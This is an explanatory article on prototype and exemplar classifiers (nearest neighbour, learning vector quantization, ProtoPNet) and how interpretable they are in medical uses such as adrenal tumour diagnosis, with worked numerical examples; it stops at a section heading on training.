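# Prototype and exemplar models as interpretable classifiers for safety-critical use

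## What prototype and exemplar classifiers are

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a skin lesion to "benign" or "malignant". Prototype and exemplar classifiers do this by comparing the new case with stored examples, and they offer the best-matching examples as the explanation. An exemplar is a training case kept in memory. A prototype represents a class or part of a class, and may be a real training case or a point that the training procedure computed from many cases. In medical imaging alone, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, counted 486 studies that use prototypes, 401 of them published from 2024 onward. These classifiers are appealing in fields where mistakes do serious harm. A doctor who knows which earlier cases led to a diagnosis can judge whether the comparison was sensible, which a probability alone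 doesn't allow.

To compare two cases, a computer needs them as numbers. For a patient record, these can be the measurements themselves. For an image, a neural network called the backbone, usually large and pretrained, typically turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers called the embedding, and the program measures distances between embeddings. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early network of this kind for handwritten digits. It compresses the 784 pixels of each image into 40 numbers and compares those with 15 prototypes. It classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly. Comparing raw pixels tends to work badly, and Li and colleagues attribute their network's better performance to the learned embedding.

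The most familiar distance is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each number. Using a different distance can change which case is nearest. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) gives a small example with the points A = (1, 1), B = (5, 1) and C = (4, 4). By Euclidean distance, B is 4 away from A and C is 4.24 away, so B is the nearer neighbour. With cubes and a cube root instead, B is still 4 away but C is 3.78 away, so C is the nearer neighbour.

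### Two ways to decide a case

The nearest-neighbour rule stores the training cases. To classify a new case, it finds the *k* stored cases closest to it and takes a vote among their classes. The vote can be a plain majority, or each neighbour's vote can be weighted by 1 divided by its distance, so that closer cases count more. The nearest-prototype rule stores only one or a few representatives per class and assigns the new case the class of the closest one.

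Suppose a clinic describes each skin lesion by two numbers. It has three benign lesions on file, at (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 2), and three malignant ones, at (7, 5), (8, 12) and (9, 13). The prototype of each class is the average of its cases, which is (4, 2) for benign and (8, 10) for malignant. A new lesion measures (6, 5).

| Rule | What decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single nearest neighbour | The malignant case at (7, 5), distance 1 | Malignant |
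| Three neighbours, majority vote | One malignant case, two benign | Benign |
| Three neighbours, votes weighted by 1/distance | Malignant 1.00, benign 0.69 | Malignant |
| Nearest prototype | Distance 3.61 to benign, 5.39 to malignant | Benign |

The disagreement comes from one unusual malignant case that lies close to the benign group. Exemplar rules keep this case, while averaging removes most of its influence. Keeping it helps if it belongs to a rare form of the disease, because it is the one relevant record. If somebody mislabelled it, the single-neighbour rule repeats the mistake. An exemplar rule can also show the nearest neighbour, a real patient with a file, whereas the average at (4, 2) matches no patient in the clinic's records.

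Neural prototype networks generalise the second rule. Li and colleagues point out that their network reduces to it when each class has one prototype and the final weights are fixed so that each class's score depends only on the distance to its own prototype. Normally the network has more prototypes and learns the weights, so the distance to every prototype, not just the closest one, contributes to the score of every class.

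### Case-based reasoning

Developers of these networks often describe them as case-based reasoning, a term that is older and broader. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, illustrate it with a physician who is examining a patient and remembers another he treated two weeks before. He uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment for the patient in front of him. Aamodt and Plaza add a condition in passing: the reminder must have come from important symptoms and not, say, from the patient's hair colour. A good deal of the trouble with prototype networks comes down to that aside. They divide the process into four steps:

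1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what those cases contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal: test it, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever will help with future problems.

A prototype network performs retrieval by computing distances, but only a limited form of reuse. It gives the new case the class of the matching prototypes without accounting for how the case differs from them. Aamodt and Plaza call this kind of copying "a trivial type of reuse". Classification by exemplars cannot adapt an old solution to new circumstances, because the answer has to be one of the existing classes. A physician, by contrast, might reason that a patient resembles an earlier one but is pregnant, and change the treatment.

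The network does not revise its solutions either, though Aamodt and Plaza note that testing a solution usually happens outside the system and that in medicine the result may take months to appear. After training, a prototype network also does not retain the new cases it sees. A nearest-neighbour classifier comes closer to retention, because its operator can add a confirmed case to its memory without retraining.

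The stored cases also contain less information. Each is a list of numbers with a class label, which Aamodt and Plaza would not call a typical case. CASEY, a heart-failure program they discuss, stored the causal explanation of each diagnosis along with the patient's features, and reused that explanation later. Li and colleagues call prototype classification a classical form of case-based reasoning, which is correct in the generic sense of the term, but a clinician who hears the term may expect all four steps.

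### Explanations built in and explanations added later

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model that was not built to provide explanations. The usual example is a heat map that highlights "important" pixels. Li and colleagues object that such procedures can produce several conflicting but convincing explanations of one decision, none of which is the real reason for it. Prototype networks instead build the explanation into the computation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using models with built-in explanations wherever the stakes are high.

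The central claim for these models is that the examples they present as an explanation are the ones they used to classify the input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), who introduced the image classifier ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That*, write that its explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". In *This looks like what?*, a survey of models that compare parts of images, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) list three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful, representative parts of the data.

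Anyone can check the weighted sum and the reliance on prototypes by reading the network's design. This check is worth doing because Le and colleagues describe models with an extra branch that bypasses the prototypes and others that discard them after training. Whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on the result of training, so reading the design is not enough to establish it.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that its proponents must prove by the same tests that post-hoc methods face. They distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The history of attention weights supports their caution. Researchers had treated these weights, which set how much a language model draws on each word,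 as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that interpretation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites the same episode and adds that many inherently interpretable designs turned out not to give faithful explanations.

A classifier may show only some of the examples it used. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, construct a case with two penguin species and five prototypes. An image's similarity scores, which rise as its distance to a prototype falls, are 1 for an emperor penguin's beak, 3 for an emperor's yellow neck patch, 1 for a black back and white belly, 8 for a royal penguin's beak and 2 for royal yellow crests. The weighted sums are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. The network classifies the image as royal and displays only its top match, the royal beak.

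A second image has the same scores, except that the emperor's beak gets 6 and the neck patch 7. The royal total is still 115, but the emperor total rises to 137, so the answer changes from royal to emperor. The top match is still the royal beak, with the same score of 8, so the display is identical for two opposite answers. Listing all five prototypes with their weights would fix the problem in this toy example, but it would not help much with the bird classifier of Chen and colleagues, which has ten prototypes for each of 200 species.

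### Prototypes and the linear classifier

In defining prototype learning, Le and colleagues warn that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. For each class, a linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. It picks the class with the highest total. Few people would call this calculation an explanation when the embedding comes from a deep network.

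The simplest prototype classifier is in fact a linear classifier, as a few lines of algebra in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) show. Write **z** for the embedding of the new case and **c**ₖ for the single prototype of class *k*. The squared Euclidean distance, with a minus sign so that higher means closer, expands to

−‖**z** − **c**ₖ‖² = −**z**·**z** + 2**c**ₖ·**z** − **c**ₖ·**c**ₖ

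The term **z**·**z** is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class is chosen. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the numbers in **z**, with weights 2**c**ₖ, plus the constant −**c**ₖ·**c**ₖ. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) reaches the same equivalence through network design, showing that a layer that computes these distances has the structure of an ordinary fully connected layer.

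In the clinic's example, the benign prototype (4, 2) is equivalent to weights of 8 and 4 and a constant of −20, and the malignant prototype (8, 10) to weights of 16 and 20 and a constant of −164. The new lesion at (6, 5) scores 48 for benign and 32 for malignant. The difference of 16 equals the difference between the lesion's squared distances to the two prototypes, 13 and 29.

The translation also works in reverse, which is more damaging to the case for interpretability. Prototypes at (5, 4) and (7, 8) would sort every lesion just as the class averages do, because the line halfway between them is the same. For two classes, any straight boundary fits infinitely many such pairs. So "this lesion is closer to the benign prototype" may carry no more information than "the benign score is higher".

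Using several prototypes per class, or a more elaborate similarity score, breaks the exact equivalence, but the worry remains because the embedding still largely determines the classification and is no easier to interpret. Le and colleagues instead attribute interpretability to how designers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real data and validate them. One such constraint is projection, the training step in which Chen and colleagues replace each learned prototype with the nearest real training patch so that they can display it.

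### What "this looks like that" claims

A display that pairs part of a new image with part of an old one implies four claims: the marked region produced the score, the old image represents the prototype, a person would see the same similarity, and seeing it improves the decision. Any of these can be false while the others are true. Le and colleagues say that displaying evidence guarantees neither its faithfulness nor its clinical usefulness, and that each needs its own evaluation. Of the 101 core papers in their survey, 26 give explicit explanations by parts or cases, and only four test whether those explanations are faithful.

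In a deep network, the numbers attached to one patch of an image usually depend on a wider area around it, so a score can draw on pixels outside the box that marks the patch on screen. This is called leakage, and it means that evidence from other regions is attributed to the marked one. The way the box is drawn can also mislead. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows a prototype whose heat map points to irrelevant background while the rectangle around it includes part of the object, so a viewer would naturally credit the object. Davoodi et al. instead outlined only the area where the activation exceeded 70%.

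Whether a training image represents a prototype depends first on what the prototype is. Li and colleagues observe that the word covers several things, including points very close to a training case and averages of many cases. An average does not correspond to any actual image. Projection solves this problem by making the prototype numerically equal to a real patch, but Elhadri and colleagues note that the match does not specify whether shape, colour or texture was responsible. Some designs show several patches for each prototype, which narrows the possibilities, but the viewer still has to guess what the patches have in common.

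People may also see no likeness between a prototype and the image region that the model matches to it. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, made ProtoPNet's explanations misleading with specially crafted noise and with ordinary JPEG compression artefacts. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a bird example in which a related model gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches that may look dissimilar to a human observer. A high score means closeness in the model's embedding. Whether that agrees with human judgment has to be tested, and psychology has its own prototype and exemplar theories of such judgment. Davoodi and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether people understand the prototype, whether they find it similar to the matched region, and whether they can follow the decision as a whole.

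Users' better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlighting because the sensible-looking explanations accompany the correct answers. Yet the highlighted words played no part in the output. Conversely, a doctor may see exactly the cases that the model used and still decide no better.

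## Learning prototypes and a distance from measured features

In the clinic's example, each prototype was the average of its class, and both measurements counted equally. An average ignores the position of the other class, so it can leave errors near the boundary that a slightly different prototype would avoid. Learning vector quantization (LVQ) is a family of methods that move the prototypes during training to reduce such errors. Later versions also learn how much each measurement should count. LVQ usually works directly on the measurements, with no neural network in between, so its prototypes are profiles of quantities that a clinician already knows.

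### Moving the prototypes

Teuvo Kohonen introduced the original algorithm, LVQ1, in the late 1980s. It starts with one or more prototypes per class and goes through the training cases repeatedly. For each case **x**:

1. Find the prototype **w** closest to **x**.
2. If **w** has the same class as **x**, move it towards **x**, to **w** + ε(**x** − **w**).
3. If **w** has a different class, move it away from **x**, to **w** − ε(**x** − **w**).

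The learning rate ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step.

Suppose class A has its prototype at (1, 1) and class B at (4, 2.2), and a training case at (2, 2) belongs to B. The squared distance from the case is 1² + 1² = 2 to A's prototype and 2² + 0.2² = 4.04 to B's, so the classifier wrongly assigns the case to A. LVQ1 adjusts only the closest prototype, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it moves A's prototype away from the case to (0.9, 0.9) and leaves B's where it is. The squared distance to A's prototype grows to 2.42, which is still less than 4.04, so the case is still misclassified. It would take four such steps in total to correct the error, and A's prototype would then be at about (0.54, 0.54).

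LVQ1 also has no cost function, which is a single quantity that training reduces. *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Nova and Estévez, 2015) adds that the prototypes need good starting positions and that training never updates some of them.

Sato and Yamada's generalized LVQ (GLVQ), published in 1996, supplies the missing cost. For each training case, d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class. The case contributes

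μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

μ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classifier is right. The total loss is the sum of μ over all training cases. Some versions first compress each μ with an S-shaped function. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) uses squared distances for d⁺ and d⁻. With these distances, the case at (2, 2) starts with a loss of (4.04 − 2) / (4.04 + 2) = 0.34.

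Training then moves both prototypes in the direction that lowers the loss. The right-class prototype moves towards the case by a fraction proportional to d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)², and the wrong-class prototype moves away by a fraction proportional to d⁺ / (d⁺ + d⁻)². In the example, one step at the same learning rate moves B's prototype to (3.96, 2.20) and A's to (0.96, 0.96), and the loss falls to 0.28. Because the sum in the denominator is squared, a case far from both prototypes hardly moves either of them, which limits the influence of outliers.

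### Learning how much each feature counts

The case at (2, 2) almost matches B's prototype on the second feature and is far from it on the first. If the first feature is mostly noise, the fault lies with the distance and not with the prototypes. One remedy is to give each feature *j* a weight λⱼ in the squared distance:

d(**x**, **w**) = Σⱼ λⱼ(xⱼ − wⱼ)²

With weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and the original prototypes, the distance to A is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.0. The distance to B is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.436, so the classifier now outputs B.

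| Setting | Distance to A | Distance to B | Cost μ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prototypes, equal weights | 2.00 | 4.04 | 0.34 | A (wrong) |
| After one LVQ1 step | 2.42 | 4.04 | 0.25 | A (wrong) |
| After one GLVQ step | 2.18 | 3.86 | 0.28 | A (wrong) |
| Original prototypes, weights 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.436 | −0.39 | B (right) |

Training finds such weights with the same cost function. With both weights at 0.5, slightly increasing the first raises μ for this case and slightly increasing the second lowers it, so training shifts weight from the first feature to the second. The predicted class changes once the first weight drops below about 0.24. Other training cases shift the weights in different directions, so the final values are a compromise among all the cases.

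Separate weights have a blind spot, which *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* (2020) points out: they miss features that matter only in combination with others. Two hormone levels might both vary widely from person to person while the gap between them separates the sick from the healthy. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ), which Schneider, Biehl and Hammer introduced in 2009, therefore replaces the list of weights with a square matrix Λ:

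d(**x**, **w**) = (**x** − **w**)ᵀ Λ (**x** − **w**), with Λ = ΩᵀΩ

Training adjusts Ω, and writing Λ as ΩᵀΩ ensures that no distance is negative. The diagonal entries of Λ weight single features, and the others weight pairs of features. With two features, if Λ has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere, the distance is ½(d₁ − d₂)², where d₁ and d₂ are the patient's differences from the prototype on the first and second features. A patient who is 3 units above the prototype on both features is at distance 0, whereas one who is 1 unit above on the first and 1 unit below on the second is at distance 2.

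Multiplying by Ω rescales and rotates the measurements before GMLVQ computes ordinary distances. With two classes and one prototype each, the boundary is therefore still a straight line or flat plane. GMLVQ is then a linear classifier like the nearest-average rule, but it chooses a better boundary.

### Reading a trained model

A prototype learned on measured features is a profile of feature values, so anyone can plot it as a bar chart next to a patient's values. The weights show which features drive the distances. If each feature has its own separate weight, the margin of each decision also splits exactly into one contribution per feature. In the worked example, the second feature favours B by 0.9 − 0.036 = 0.864 and the first favours A by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so B wins by 0.564. This explanation is faithful by construction because it is the calculation itself. With a full matrix, part of the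 margin comes from pairs of features, which are harder to describe to a clinician.

The usual summary of a GMLVQ model is each feature's relevance, its entry on the diagonal of Λ. *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations* (2025) explains that Λ stretches the data along a set of perpendicular directions, and that a feature's relevance is the sum of its squared shares in these directions, each multiplied by the direction's importance. Squaring removes the sign, so a high relevance does not show which class high values of the feature point to, though the prototypes help with that.

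Relevances are comparable only when the features share a scale. If a laboratory reports a hormone in milligrams instead of micrograms, its values become a thousand times smaller, and its relevance must be a million times larger to produce the same distances. The standard precaution is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation before training.

Correlated features are a harder problem because the ranking of features can change while every decision stays the same. Suppose the laboratory enters the second feature of the worked example twice. Weights of 0.45 on each copy give the same distances as 0.9 on one and nothing on the other. A full matrix makes this worse because it can put a large weight on the difference between the two copies. That difference is always zero, so the weight affects no decision, but it raises the relevance of both copies. Prete, Abdi and colleagues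 (2026), in *Endocrine and metabolic determinants of cardiometabolic risk in mild autonomous cortisol secretion*, warn of a related effect, in which a steroid can have a high relevance because it varies together with others from the same pathway, even when its average hardly differs between the groups. Retraining on many random subsets of the data shows whether a ranking is at least stable.

A feature with low relevance can still carry information. In *IRMA*, Lövdal, van Veen and colleagues (2025) trained GMLVQ to recognise which of four centres had supplied a healthy person's brain scan. They then removed the direction that the model had relied on most, retrained it, and repeated the process. Its accuracy fell to chance only after six rounds. A single trained model had therefore used only a few of the available clues, and a person reading its relevances would have taken the rest to be unimportant.

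Prototype positions are also easy to overinterpret. The LVQ cost function rewards separation, not typicality, although Nova and Estévez describe the prototypes as typical members of a class. In the worked example, every push moves A's prototype further from B, and only the pull of A's own cases keeps it among them. If a class has two distinct forms, a single prototype may settle between them, where no patient lies. In GMLVQ, a prototype can also differ from a patient in directions to which Λ gives almost no weight. The difference would stand out on a bar chart but have almost no effect on the decision. Showing the nearest real patients beside the prototype makes all three problems easier to notice.

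More prototypes per class can represent several forms of a disease, but they also have drawbacks. Nova and Estévez report a mathematical bound on the error for new cases that depends on the number of prototypes but not on the number of features. With one prototype for every training case, the method becomes the single-nearest-neighbour rule, and any mislabelled records become prototypes too. Extra prototypes may also represent only a few odd cases, or stay near their starting positions because they are never the closest. A builder would do well to start with one prototype per class and add another only if accuracy on held-out patients improves.

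### Adrenal tumours: from 147 patients to 2,017

The adrenal glands sit on top of the kidneys and produce steroid hormones. About 5% of body scans reveal an unexpected adrenal mass. Most are harmless adenomas, but a few are adrenocortical carcinomas, cancers with a poor outlook that surgery can cure only if doctors catch them early. Scans alone distinguish the two poorly, and many patients have operations for tumours that turn out to be benign.

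*Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Biomarker Tool for Detecting Malignancy* (Arlt, Biehl and colleagues, 2011) trained GMLVQ on the levels of 32 steroids in 24-hour urine samples from 102 patients with adenomas and 45 with carcinomas. *Matrix Relevance LVQ in Steroid Metabolomics Based Classification of Adrenal Tumors* (Biehl, Schneider and colleagues, 2012) describes the setup. The researchers took logarithms of the measurements, scaled them against values from 88 healthy people, and standardised them again within each training set. Each class had one prototype, which started at the average of a random half of that class's training cases. When a measurement was missing, they left that steroid out of the distance. They trained on 133 patients, tested on the other 14, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits.

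The table shows the average results on test patients. Sensitivity is the share of carcinomas that the model detects, and specificity is the share of adenomas that it correctly identifies. The decision threshold here makes the two equal. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen carcinoma as more suspicious than a randomly chosen adenoma.

| Method | Steroids | AUC | Sensitivity = specificity |
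|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, equal weights | 32 | 0.873 | 82% |
| Separate feature weights | 32 | 0.928 | 86% |
| GMLVQ, full matrix | 32 | 0.965 | 90% |
| GMLVQ | 9 | 0.960 | 88% |
| GMLVQ | 3 | 0.942 | 87% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 32 | 0.925 | 87% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 9 | 0.957 | not given |

Learning the distance helped. Two steroids that predicted little on their own, and had low weights in the model that weighted each steroid separately, were useful as a pair in the full matrix. The three most relevant steroids were the same in more than 95% of the runs. All three are breakdown products of hormone precursors, which Arlt and colleagues explain by the fact that carcinoma cells begin to make steroid hormones but often do not finish. The relevances also made it possible to select a panel of nine steroids, few enough for a faster laboratory method.

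Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier that long predates LVQ, overfitted the training data with all 32 steroids but nearly matched GMLVQ with nine. Logistic regression also failed on the full set and came close on the smaller ones. GMLVQ contributed to these results by selecting the smaller sets, but the prototypes themselves added little accuracy. Even a single steroid may be enough to classify tumours well. *Future Directions in Diagnosis, Prognosis and Disease Monitoring of Adrenocortical Carcinoma*, a review, lists a small retrospective study in which a cut-off on the most informative of the three steroids separated carcinomas from other adrenal disorders with 100% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

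The choice of patients also made the 2011 task easier than the clinical one. Only nine of the 45 carcinoma patients had a tumour that had not spread, and *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?* argues that metastatic cancers pose no real diagnostic challenge. The median carcinoma measured 90 mm across and the median adenoma 26 mm. Arlt and colleagues found no effect of size or spread on the main steroid patterns, but nine patients are too few to confirm this.

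EURINE-ACT tested GMLVQ prospectively. Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*, trained the model on 15 steroids measured in 139 earlier patients with the faster laboratory method, then applied it to people with newly discovered adrenal masses at specialist centres. Tissue examination or follow-up supplied the true diagnosis. The analysts did not know that diagnosis when they ran the test, and the treating doctors never saw the result. Bancos and colleagues excluded seven of the 21 centres because doctors there had favoured large, suspicious masses when recruiting. Typically, 35% of cases at those centres were carcinomas, against 3.9% elsewhere. The remaining centres had 2,017 participants, of whom 98 had carcinoma.

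The AUC was 0.946, close to the 2011 figure despite the harder mix of patients. The model sorted patients into low-, moderate- and high-risk groups. The next table compares its high-risk result with the two usual warning signs, a diameter of at least 4 cm and a suspicious scan.

| Positive result | Carcinomas (of 98) | Other tumours (of 1,919) | Chance that a positive is carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
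| Diameter of at least 4 cm | 96 | 392 | 19.7% |
| Suspicious scan | 97 | 396 | 19.7% |
| High-risk steroid profile | 83 | 157 | 34.6% |
| Diameter and scan | 95 | 152 | 38.5% |
| All three | 81 | 25 | 76.4% |

On its own, the steroid test missed more cancers than either size or scan, placing 13 carcinomas in the moderate-risk group and two in the low-risk group. It is useful for reducing false alarms. Adding it to size and scan cut them from 152 to 25, but it also moved 14 carcinomas out of the top-risk group, 12 of them to moderate risk. The potential benefit is considerable, since by the investigators' count 245 of the 563 participants who had surgery did not need it.

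Bancos and colleagues had set the threshold so that a high-risk result would mean a probability of carcinoma above 65%, but on its own, the result meant a probability of 34.6%. This figure depends heavily on how common carcinoma is among the patients tested. A high-risk result multiplied the odds of carcinoma by 10.4. That would give a probability of about 81% among the training patients, 29% of whom had carcinoma, but it gives 35% when only 4.9% have it. Anyone who moves a prototype classifier from a curated dataset to a clinic should expect a similar drop, however good the prototypes are.

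The study also included 65 patients with other malignant tumours. The model had prototypes only for adenoma and adrenocortical carcinoma, and it rated 30 of these patients as low risk. The rating was correct in that none of the 30 had adrenocortical carcinoma, but a doctor who took "low risk" to mean "benign" would have been wrong about all of them. An LVQ model assigns every input to one of its known classes unless its builder adds a reject option.

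EURINE-ACT is strong evidence that a small prototype model can keep its accuracy in new patients. It provides much less evidence about the explanations, because Bancos and colleagues compared the model with imaging, not with another classifier on the same steroids, and no doctor used the prototypes or relevances to make a decision. The interpretability had earlier helped researchers choose and make sense of the steroids.

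Later work has had mixed results. *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Novel Tool for Detection* (Chortis, Bancos and colleagues, including Arlt and Biehl, 2019) used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to detect carcinoma that returns after surgery, and reached 81% sensitivity and specificity. Prete and colleagues returned to GMLVQ with 1,240 of the EURINE-ACT patients, to separate benign tumours that produce slightly too much cortisol from those that produce no excess hormone. The AUC was only 0.75. They describe the condition as part of a continuum, which may explain the low AUC, because when patients differ by degree, most of them lie between the prototypes.

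### Where measured features stop being enough

The adrenal work suggests that LVQ is a sensible choice when there are tens of measurements, each with an agreed meaning that is the same for every patient, as with steroid values. A few hundred cases or fewer were enough for training, but Ω alone had 1,024 entries in the 2011 model, so tests on new patients were essential. In such a setting, a builder should also fit logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis. If accuracy is similar, the choice depends on whether people find a comparison of profiles more useful than a list of coefficients, and on conveniences such as LVQ's handling of missing values.

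Raw images break the assumption that each number means the same thing in every case. Suppose an image is a strip of five pixels, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark. The prototype for "lesion" is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the prototype for "no lesion" is all zeros. A new image shows the same lesion one pixel to the right, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Its squared distance is 2 to the lesion prototype and 1 to the empty one, so the classifier outputs "no lesion". Weighting each pixel separately cannot fix this. The distance to the lesion prototype becomes the weight of the second pixel plus that of the third, and the distance to the empty prototype becomes the weight of the third alone, so the empty prototype is never further away. A full matrix could add up the brightness of all five pixels and so recognise the lesion anywhere, but it would also treat a faint glow of 0.2 in every pixel as the same lesion, because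 the total is also 1.

The size of the matrix is another obstacle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a full Λ would have more than 22 billion entries. Restricting Ω to a few rows leaves fewer entries to learn, but the calculation is still a weighted sum of the values at fixed pixel positions, and it cannot adjust when an object moves, turns or changes size.

GMLVQ can work on images after enough preparation. Before applying it to brain scans, Lövdal and colleagues aligned every scan to a standard brain, smoothed the images to a common level, kept only the grey matter, evened out overall brightness and reduced each scan to 31 features. This is feasible for brains, which have the same layout in everyone, but a skin lesion or a bird in a photograph has no standard template to align to.

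Lövdal and colleagues trained a GMLVQ model to distinguish Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies, with the patients for each disease coming from a different centre. Its balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that it classified correctly, was 0.78 in cross-validation. When each disease came from a different centre than in training, balanced accuracy fell to 0.41, not far above the 0.33 expected from random guessing. They estimated that roughly half of the information the model used to tell the diseases apart was specific to the centres. Removing the six centre-related directions raised accuracy on the new patients to 0.59. The researchers could measure and remove these directions because GMLVQ's simple form makes the directions behind its decisions explicit.

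For photographs and most other images, a neural network usually produces the features. Its embedding can tolerate shifts and changes of size that make pixel comparisons fail. But the numbers in an embedding have no names, so a clinician cannot interpret a weight of 0.9 on the second number and can no longer read the prototype as a profile.

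## Building a network that compares parts of an image with stored cases

A prototype made of unnamed numbers can serve as an explanation only if it comes with a picture. Li and colleagues produced the picture with a decoder, a network that turns an embedding back into pixels. Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPNet without a decoder and instead tied each prototype to a patch of a real training photograph. Many later networks keep ProtoPNet's basic design and change one or two components.

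### Why decoded prototypes failed on photographs

Li and colleagues trained their network to minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

1. The cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right class a low probability.
2. The squared difference between each training image and the decoder's reconstruction of it.
3. The average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training image in the embedding.
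4. The average squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype.

An experiment on computer-rendered cars, where the task was to recognise the viewing angle, showed what the last two terms do. Without the third term, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without the fourth, some prototypes resembled each other and the set no longer covered the data.

Even on simple images, a decoded prototype can mislead. One of the 15 digit prototypes looks like a 2, but its weights connect it more strongly to 7 and 8 than to 2. The car prototypes all had the same average colour, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the network had learned to ignore colour when classifying the car's angle.

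Averaging is also a likely reason why decoders do badly on photographs. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes from natural images. If a pixel is white in half of the images that match an embedding and black in the other half, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is grey. Photographs of birds vary so much in pose, lighting and foliage that this applies to many pixels. An embedding that recorded every leaf would avoid the blur, but would contain many details that do not help to identify the species.

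A second drawback of whole-image prototypes is that a single distance cannot separate similarity in one feature from similarity in another. For example, a bird can have the head of one known example and the pose of another.

### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet compares patches. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) still describes this family of models by the same three components: a backbone, a layer that compares its output with prototypes, and a final weighted sum. For a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the calculation runs as follows:

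1. The backbone turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, which is the embedding of one patch.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes its squared distance d² to all 49 patches.
3. It converts each squared distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive constant.
4. For each prototype, it keeps the highest of the 49 scores.
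5. For each class, it multiplies every prototype's score by a weight and adds the results. A final step, the softmax, turns the class totals into probabilities.

With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, a decision uses 2,000 scores and 400,000 weights.

The logarithm makes the score most sensitive to close matches. Halving d² from 2 to 1 adds about 0.29 to the score, while halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds about 0.68. The constant ε prevents division by zero and caps the score of a perfect match at log(1/ε), which is 9.2 if ε is 0.0001.

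The score never reaches zero, however large the distance, and one of the 49 patches always scores highest. Even a photograph of an empty lawn would therefore have a best match for every prototype, and the program could draw a box around that patch, so a viewer needs to see the score as well as the box.

Keeping only the maximum also discards where the match occurred and how many patches matched. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) describes a variant for distinguishing malignant from benign lesions that instead averages the best 5% of positions. On a 7 by 7 grid, the average would cover two or three patches, so a single chance match would matter less.

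To display a match, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of values. Checking whether the pixels inside that rectangle produced the score requires separate tests.

### A sparrow, worked through

Chen and colleagues give the scores for a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its best-matching patch scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against a prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species. Solving the formula for d² gives about 0.0195 for the first and 0.31 for the second, if ε is at most 0.0001.

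At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With these two prototypes alone, the totals are:

| Evidence | Clay-coloured sparrow | Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Match to clay-coloured head, 3.954 | +3.954 | −1.977 |
| Match to Brewer's head, 1.447 | −0.724 | +1.447 |
| Total | 3.23 | −0.53 |

If there were no other classes, the softmax would turn this gap of 3.76 into a probability of 97.7% for the clay-coloured sparrow.

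The negative weights account for a third of the gap but don't affect which class has the highest total. If S is the sum of a class's own scores and T is the sum of all scores, the class total is S − 0.5(T − S), or 1.5S − 0.5T. T is the same for every class, so the class with the largest S always has the highest total, and the negative weights only increase the differences between class totals by half. This no longer holds once training makes the weights unequal.

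### Training in three stages

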